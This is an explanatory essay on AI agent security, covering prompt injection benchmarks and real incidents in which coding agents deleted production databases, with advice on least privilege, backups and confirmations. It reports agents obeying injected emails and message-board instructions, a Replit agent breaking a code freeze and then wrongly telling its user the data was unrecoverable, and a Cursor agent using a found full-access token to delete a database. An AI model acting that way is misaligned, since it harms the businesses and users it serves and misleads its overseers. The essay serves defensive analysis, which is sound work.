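The agents that broke into Hugging Face chose their own methods, but an agent can also exceed its authority because an outsider tells it to. Suppose the online shop's agent reads the support inbox, where customers report double charges, and holds credentials for the repository so it can release fixes. One email looks like a bug report but also contains instructions for the agent to send those credentials to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the sender can get into the shop's code without attacking its computers.

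Prompt injection occurs when text an agent reads gets it to follow instructions from someone other than its user. The programmer Simon Willison introduced the term in 2022.

### Instructions and data in one text

Before each step, the harness combines its own instructions, the manager's request and whatever the agent has read into one text for the model. Labels mark where each piece came from, and developers train models to give the manager's words more weight than a stranger's email, but a trained model can still get this wrong. An ordinary program can separate instructions from data more strictly. If a customer types a command into the name field, a well-written program just stores it as a name. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists this separation among the protections that agents like OpenClaw lack.

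Much of the agent's job is acting on requests from other people. Customers email to ask for refunds, and bug reports list the steps to reproduce a bug. Telling the agent to ignore all such instructions therefore wouldn't work. It has to infer which ones the manager would want it to carry out.

Models are less reliable at resisting indirect attacks, which reach the agent through material such as emails, web pages and code repositories, than direct ones, in which a user openly tries to override their rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks and about 0.05% of direct ones in OpenAI's tests.

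### Why a high success rate doesn't protect an agent

A benchmark estimates how often an agent fails on a sample of inputs, while an attacker searches for one input that makes it fail. If f(x) is the chance that the agent fails on input x, the two are interested in different quantities:

benchmark: the average of f(x) over the sampled inputs

attacker: the largest f(x) over any input the attacker can send

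Suppose the shop's agent handles 99.99% of customer emails correctly but always obeys one kind of message that no customer would write. Testing the agent on a million customer emails wouldn't reveal the weakness. An attacker who finds it only has to send one email, and can then try the same message on every other company that uses the model.

Concentrated failures are also less manageable when there is an attacker, because the manager doesn't choose what strangers send to the inbox.

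Results from simulated workplaces support measuring task completion and safety separately. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents mock email, calendar, document and chat services. With OpenClaw as the harness, the top five models completed 53% to 63% of the ordinary tasks and had unsafe action rates of 7% to 23%, but the two rankings showed no consistent relationship. The unsafe actions included obeying injected instructions and making mistakes that involved no attacker, such as deleting protected emails.

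### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison also gave the best-known account of when injection becomes dangerous. In 2025 he used the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. For coding agents, the third condition should also include the ability to change outside systems, such as the code on a live site.

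The shop's agent meets all three conditions. If it read only the manager's messages, an outsider couldn't instruct it. If it held no credentials or customer records, there would be little to steal, and if it couldn't send or release anything, whatever it found would stay inside the shop. Least privilege can remove one of these conditions, but an email account meets all three by itself because it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send replies.

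The condition mainly concerns data theft, so an agent that doesn't meet it can still do other kinds of damage. For example, an agent with no secrets to leak could follow an injected instruction to delete payment records.

The three parts also don't have to come together in a single session. Agents like OpenClaw keep notes and standing instructions in files that they load later. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested whether attacks could get into such files and whether the files could then cause harmful actions. On OpenClaw and a similar platform, Nanobot, the average success rate was above 60% for each. Giving one session the inbox and another the repository credentials therefore doesn't separate them if both sessions use the same memory.

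### What SafeClawBench found about hardening

*SafeClawBench*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, uses 436 adversarial tasks to test agents that run continuously with access to a user's files, accounts and credentials. The researchers planted marked credentials in copies of real agent platforms and checked nine output channels for leaks. The highest overall attack success rate was 69%. SeClaw, a hardened variant of OpenClaw, cut the rate for GPT-5.4 from 69% to 22%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was near 20% on every platform, and SeClaw barely lowered it.

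Those totals cover much more than prompt injection. Niu and colleagues describe what appears to be a revised version of the benchmark, with 406 tasks and very similar overall results. Only 100 of those tasks test injection through a document or email that the user has asked the agent to read. The rest involve things like malicious add-ons, tampered memory, and credentials that leak during an ordinary request. On the 100 injection tasks, the success rates were:

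| Model | OpenClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 65% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 71% |

Hardening more than halved the rate for GPT-5.4, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with it. The six-point rises for Opus and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be chance with only 100 tasks. Niu and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's result to required fields in SeClaw's tools, which the model filled with real credentials that it had left out of its messages on OpenClaw. That would explain leaks, but most of the injection tasks test whether a document can change the agent's decision or action, so there is probably another cause.

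Part of SeClaw's overall advantage comes from not loading plugins that run inside the agent's own software and bypass the model. Malicious plugins of this kind succeeded every time on the other two platforms, whichever model was running, and never on SeClaw, but SeClaw's users lose the useful ones too. SeClaw's filter for incoming text reduced attacks much less. Attack success on the kinds of injection it targets was only 6 percentage points lower than on OpenClaw, averaged over the five models.

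Attacks also succeed more often through some routes than others. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 120 attacks in simulated workplaces. Attacks worked 69.4% of the time through skills (files of instructions that an agent treats as its operating procedures), 60.5% through email and 38.4% through web pages. On OpenClaw, overall attack success rates ranged from 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75% for GPT-5.1. The most resistant model never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action.

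*ClawGuard* (2026) found that injection through documents and web pages was already largely ineffective against the models with the strongest safety training, while attacks through skills and outside tool servers still worked well. The first finding is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4's 61%. One possible reason for the difference is that *ClawGuard* used established collections of attacks for documents and web pages, which developers have had time to train against.

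### How the rates rise with repeated attempts

Later models resist injection much better. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs a benchmark that measures how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. OpenAI reports results for its models on 1,810 of the firm's attacks, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures:

| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts | Reported by |
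|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |

The two companies may have used different sets of attacks or different safeguards, so the table is better for comparing models from the same developer. All six models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Newer models have usually done better, but an upgrade isn't necessarily safer. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't stay within its authority.

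These figures are pass@15 from the attacker's side. A rate per attempt looks much more reassuring. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, so about 0.21% got through. If each attempt had an equal and independent chance of that size, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9979^1000 ≈ 88%

Real attack attempts don't all have the same, independent chance of success, as an older result shows. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same, independent chance, attackers would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts and almost 100% long before the 200th. Some situations must therefore have resisted nearly every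 attempt. Users in those situations are safer, but an attacker can move on to others. With safeguards, 57.1% of attacks still succeeded within 200 attempts.

In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts against the same model failed. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites Anthropic's tests of coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. A company could reasonably worry less about an agent that only edits code in such an environment. But the shop's agent also reads customers' emails, which the coding results don't cover.

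For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. According to The Decoder, this holds only with two extra protections, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time against the less capable Sonnet 5, so the stronger model was easier to hijack.

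Zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios, by the rule of three. But an attacker will look for inputs unlike those in the test. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### People fall for phishing too

Employees also obey fraudulent messages, and companies still give them email accounts and passwords. If agents were no easier to fool than people, the risk of prompt injection alone would be an odd reason to refuse them access.

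The injection tests don't show whether people or agents are easier to fool. In *ClawSafety*, 60.5% of email attacks succeeded, but Wei and colleagues tested only agents. Their emails imitated trusted senders, and they counted an attack as successful only if the agent did something harmful. Companies that test their staff with fake phishing emails often count clicks on a link, which is an earlier step. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same jobs and messages, then count the same harmful actions. A current model with good safeguards might well do better than a tired employee.

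Once an attacker has fooled an agent, the agent's speed makes the attack harder to stop. An employee who has agreed to send a file to a stranger may take an hour to find it, and may mention the odd request to a colleague in the meantime. An agent could find and send the file within a minute, at night, before anyone has seen the email that asked for it. Automatic checks can work that fast, but by the time a manager reads the log the next morning, the file has already been sent.

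An attacker can also practice on a copy of the agent, which nobody can do with a human bookkeeper. They can often buy access to the model the shop uses and try messages in private until one works, so the shop would see only the final attempt. The same message may work on other products too, since some share an underlying model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same model with different safeguards.

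Shared weaknesses can let one attack claim many more victims, even when the average failure rate is the same. Suppose an attacker sends one message to 1,000 shops. If each has a human clerk with an independent 1% chance of being fooled, about 10 shops will be victims, and almost never more than 25. If all the shops use identical agents that are fooled by the same 1% of messages, a random message has a 1% chance of fooling all 1,000 and otherwise fools none. The average is still 10, but an attacker who has tested messages beforehand will send one that fools every agent.

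Real agents aren't quite so alike, because companies use different harnesses and instructions. *ClawSafety* found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% to 48.6% of the time overall, depending on the harness. A message that works on one company's agent may therefore fail on another's.

Agents can also pass bad instructions to each other. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how its models responded to a message board containing instructions to act improperly, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, although Astra engaged with the board in 27%. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so Sol's rate in ordinary work should be much lower.

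Defenders also benefit from having many copies of one model. When a developer finds a new attack, it can train the model against it and update every copy, while a company has to train its employees one by one. Training against automated attacks probably explains much of the improvement from Sol to Astra. But the update comes only after someone has noticed the attack, and by then the attacker may already have the shop's credentials.

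## Agents with production access: accidents, review and permissions

An agent can do serious damage with its credentials even when nobody is attacking it. Programmers usually try out changes in a separate copy of a system, called a test or staging environment, before applying them to production, the live version that customers use. Since 2025, several agents doing ordinary work have damaged production because they had broader permissions than their tasks required.

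### Two deleted databases

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from a user's description. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying it out. Fortune (2025) reports that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. But it still had write access to the production database, so the freeze depended on the agent following those instructions.

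The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version, couldn't recover the data. That was wrong too. Lemkin says in a post quoted by LatestLY that the rollback worked. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Separating the databases is probably the most useful of these changes, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

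The second case happened at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it without asking.

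The agent found a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, on the user's computer. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's side of the story. The token had access to everything in the account, the broadest level Railway offers. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway concedes that it hadn't made the choice clear to users.

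Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but a delete command sent directly to its servers, like the agent's, took effect immediately. The agent's command also made the backups appear to be gone. Techzine reported that the latest restore point was months old and that some data couldn't be recovered. Railway, which also keeps off-site backups for disasters, later said it had recovered everything. In the meantime, some rental companies couldn't find the records of people arriving to collect their cars.

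Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands, and it now also delays deleting backups. It has promised to make it clearer what each token can access.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. The Russian security site SecurityLab (2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups restored only part of the data. These cases make the news because they went badly, so they don't show how often such accidents happen.

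### Amazon's outages

Amazon's retail outages in March 2026 are harder to attribute to AI. *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times report in Ars Technica, quotes an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents." According to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and Amazon had deleted the reference to AI from the later one.

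Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, the permission belonged to the engineer, who could have caught the AI's error before it affected the live site but did not.

NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible for a disruption on 2 March that led to 120,000 lost orders. An outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. According to the documents, its cause was a change that went live without the formal documentation and approval process, and NDTV mentions no AI involvement. Engineers were able to repair the site both times, but this didn't recover orders from customers who had shopped elsewhere.

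Amazon then began a 90-day safety reset for about 335 important systems, NDTV reports. Engineers had to document each change, get two people to review it, and use automated checks. In a statement, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts could be accurate if the rules applied to engineers whether or not they used AI.

### Why a rare loss can outweigh many small ones

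Lemkin and PocketOS got their data back, but a company deciding whether to give an agent production access has to allow for permanent data loss. A calculation with invented figures shows how much that possibility can matter.

Suppose a company is choosing between two agents for 1,000 tasks. Agent A makes a routine error in 0.5% of tasks, and each one costs $200 to fix. It also has production access, and with it a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of causing a $1 million loss. Agent B makes routine errors four times as often, in 2% of tasks, but has no production access. The expected loss, meaning the average over many repetitions, is

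N × (e × c + s × L)

where N is the number of tasks, e and c are the chance and cost of a routine error, and s and L are the chance and cost of a severe one.

| | Agent A, with production access | Agent B, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | 5 × $200 = $1,000 | 20 × $200 = $4,000 |
| Severe losses | 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000 | $0 |
| Expected loss | $101,000 | $4,000 |

Agent A has a higher success rate than the other agent, but its expected loss is about 25 times as high. It makes 50 times as many routine errors as severe failures, but each severe failure costs 5,000 times as much, so severe failures cost 100 times as much in total. Eliminating all of A's routine errors would save only $1,000.

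The company would probably not notice this from experience. A has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of getting through all 1,000 tasks without a severe failure. If it does, A costs about $1,000 and B about $4,000, and a manager comparing the two would reasonably conclude that A is better.

To match B, A's chance of a severe loss would have to fall to about 1 in 333,000. By the rule of three, showing that with 95% confidence would take about a million tasks without a severe loss.

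It's much easier to make the accident cheaper. Suppose a good backup cuts the cost of an accident from $1 million to $20,000, mostly from business lost while engineers restore the data. A's expected loss falls to $3,000, which is less than B's. But if the backup fails in one accident out of ten, A's expected loss rises to $12,800. It stays below B's only if the backup fails in no more than about 1% of accidents.

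Production access can also be worth its risk. The difference between the two agents is $97 a task, so if A saves a company more than an hour of an engineer's time on every task, the company might come out ahead with A even without a backup. That reasoning suits a large company, which can absorb an occasional million-dollar loss. The online shop might go bankrupt the first time, so it can't rely on an average over many tasks.

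### What happened to review when output doubled

Most companies rely on a person to read an agent's code before it reaches production. The best evidence on how well this works is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

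The company hit the target after ten months. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of that increase is due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with others at the company in the same month, and their main estimate was an increase of 46%. Conditions were also favorable, because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories.

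By the usual measures, quality held up fairly well. The share of pull requests that got merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Review changed much more:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
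| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before, the company now had 310. Based on these percentages, the number that drew a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more reviewing than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

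Reviewers may approve a change silently because they read it carefully and found nothing to say, and half the company's pull requests got only silent approval even before AI wrote most of the code. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if people have a fixed amount of time for careful review and approve the rest after a quick look.

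The amount of code was a larger problem than how reviewers treated it. Reviewers don't seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written code. Compared with other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, and adjusting for size, those written with AI were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

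The steady reversal rate is some comfort, since a collapse in quality would probably have raised it. But teams reverse a change only after someone notices that it's wrong, so the rate doesn't include unnoticed failures. He and colleagues also note that their measures don't cover outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. After all, the maintainers in METR's study found plenty to object to in code that had passed its tests.

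Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. It counts a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it. The review rate stayed near 80% for pull requests without signs of AI use and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs.

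That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so much of it probably comes from a few people who submit a great many pull requests. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. A fairer comparison, which follows the same repositories over time, shows it falling from about 50% in early 2024 to 40%. These contributors' work was already getting less review than other people's before coding agents arrived.

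*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who didn't own the code they were changing. Their AI-assisted changes were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones. They still merged faster, perhaps because they were smaller and more focused.

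None of these studies measures how carefully anyone read the code. A company could measure this by planting known bugs in a sample of changes and counting how many its reviewers catch before release. If reviewers catch nine in ten bugs when they review five changes a day, but four in ten when they review twenty, the company can estimate how much agent-written code it can safely accept.

### Limits on what an agent can do

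Since reviewers miss things, companies also restrict what an agent can do. Least privilege is the rule that a worker or program gets only the permissions its current task needs. A Railway token that worked only in the staging environment would have made the PocketOS deletion impossible, whatever the agent decided. Such limits make an agent less autonomous, because it gets stuck whenever a task needs more permissions than someone predicted. The shop's agent can't trace the double charges without payment records, so the manager might let it read them but not change them.

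Least privilege also has to cover credentials that the agent might find. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but a token for the whole account was stored on the same computer, so in practice the agent could do anything the token allowed. Giving an agent a restricted account on an engineer's laptop may likewise restrict very little if the engineer's passwords are saved there too.

Short-lived credentials reduce the risk from forgotten tokens because they stop working after a set time. Railway recommends a newer way of connecting agents that lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach and leaves no token on the computer. An agent that works overnight may have to stop when its credentials expire unless a program renews them automatically, which restores some of the risk. A time limit also doesn't prevent mistakes made while the credential is valid, since an agent with a ten-minute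 token can still delete a database in nine seconds.

A separate test environment gives the agent more autonomy while it works. The agent can try anything, break things and start again, which is how agents do their best work. But somebody has to move the result to production afterwards, and the test environment may behave differently from production. If the shop's double charges happen only when the real payment company responds slowly, a fix could work in testing and fail on the live site.

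The separation also has to work in practice. The SC Media UK headline *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an accident involving junctions, which are folders that link to other folders. A program that deletes everything in a test folder can follow a junction and delete files outside it.

Backups and delayed deletion barely limit an agent's autonomy, since it can keep working without asking anyone. They mainly require storage and checking that a restore works. The credentials an agent uses for the data shouldn't also let it delete the backups. A backup can't unsend an email or recover an order the shop never received. Delayed deletion can also get in the way of a legitimate deletion, for example when a customer asks the shop to erase their personal data.

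Requiring confirmation before irreversible actions reduces an agent's autonomy the most. If an agent starts an eight-hour job at midnight and needs approval at one o'clock, it may sit idle until somebody wakes up. Frequent requests also create the problem that He and colleagues observed in code review, because a person who gets fifty requests a day will probably stop reading them. Railway's dashboard reduces interruptions by collecting changes to a project and showing them together before they take effect. Companies can also require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo, and let the agent restart a test server without approval.

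The system has to enforce the confirmation, because an instruction to the agent may not be enough. Replit's agent had been told to wait for approval and didn't. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume with a standard command, which a fixed set of tools prevents only if it leaves the command out or requires somebody to approve it. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the fixed set of tools in Railway's newer connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

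### Employees make mistakes too

All these limits existed before AI agents, because people also delete databases. Amazon makes this argument about another incident, a December 2025 outage of one of its cloud services in one region. The Financial Times blamed the AI tool Kiro. Amazon says the cause was a role misconfigured with overly broad permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

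Amazon has an interest in defending its AI products, but its argument is good. The outage that lost Amazon 6.3 million orders happened after someone skipped an approval process, and NDTV's account doesn't mention AI. A careful agent with restricted access may well be safer than a tired engineer with administrator access, but there are no good figures on how often engineers cause comparable accidents per task, so nobody can say whether agents are worse.

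The argument works best for code, which can go through the same release controls whether a person or an agent wrote it, as Gearset's product head proposed. But those controls work only on changes that pass through them. PocketOS's agent sent one command straight to the cloud host, so no reviewer had a chance to see it.

The comparison also fails on the volume of code to review. Engineers review each other's work, so a company that hires more of them usually gets more reviewers along with more code. Adding agents increases the amount of code but not the number of human reviewers. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers handled the extra work. They might catch many mistakes, but a reviewer based on a model similar to the coding agent's may miss the same mistakes the agent does.

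An agent's speed makes accidents, like attacks, harder to stop. In nine seconds, nobody at PocketOS could have noticed what was happening, let alone stopped it. Abdelwahab adds that a person who realizes they've made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. He gives no data for this, and plenty of people have made outages worse by rushing to fix them, but an agent can take many more wrong steps before a colleague checks on it.

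Liability is less clear. The shop has to answer to its customers whether a person or an agent charged them twice, but responsibility for an agent's mistake can be spread across several companies. At PocketOS, one company made the model, another made Cursor, Railway hosted the database, and the token was on PocketOS's own computer. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said he had contacted lawyers. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway appeared to admit some culpability. Neither an agent nor most employees could repay a million-dollar loss, but an employee can be fired for causing one.

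### Sorting tasks by checking and undoing

A manager can decide how much freedom to give an agent by asking how easily someone can check the result and how easily they can undo it. The shop has jobs of every kind:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Fixing a bug in a copy of the code, with good tests. The agent can work alone. | Sending refunds from a list of double charges. The agent prepares the list and a person approves it before any money moves. |
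| **Hard to check** | Drafting a report on why refunds rose. The agent writes it, and someone who knows the records reads it before anyone acts on it. | Deleting payment records that look like duplicates. A person decides, and the agent at most suggests candidates. |

Undoing also depends on checking, because people can undo only the mistakes they notice in time. A 48-hour delay on deletions is long enough if the agent deletes a database and the whole site goes down, but not if it deletes 30 payment records that nobody looks at until the audit in March. For anything that's hard to check, the shop should assume it will discover errors late and keep old versions for much longer.

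Sometimes it isn't clear whether an agent's action went through. In November 2026 a software fault disrupted Microsoft 365 for about 24 hours. Agents didn't cause it, but Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* argues that an agent that loses its connection in the middle of an order could place the order again once service returns. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online payment services closed over the weekend while staff checked them, even though Microsoft had begun restoring its own services, whereas an agent trying to finish its task might try again without checking.

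The shop can move some jobs into a safer part of the table. A test that makes a payment time out can make a hard-to-check bug fix easy to check. Marking payment records as hidden instead of deleting them makes a mistake easy to reverse. If every payment and refund request carries a unique number, the payment system can recognize and ignore a repeated request, so an agent that tries again after an outage won't pay the same refund twice. The same number would also prevent many double charges.
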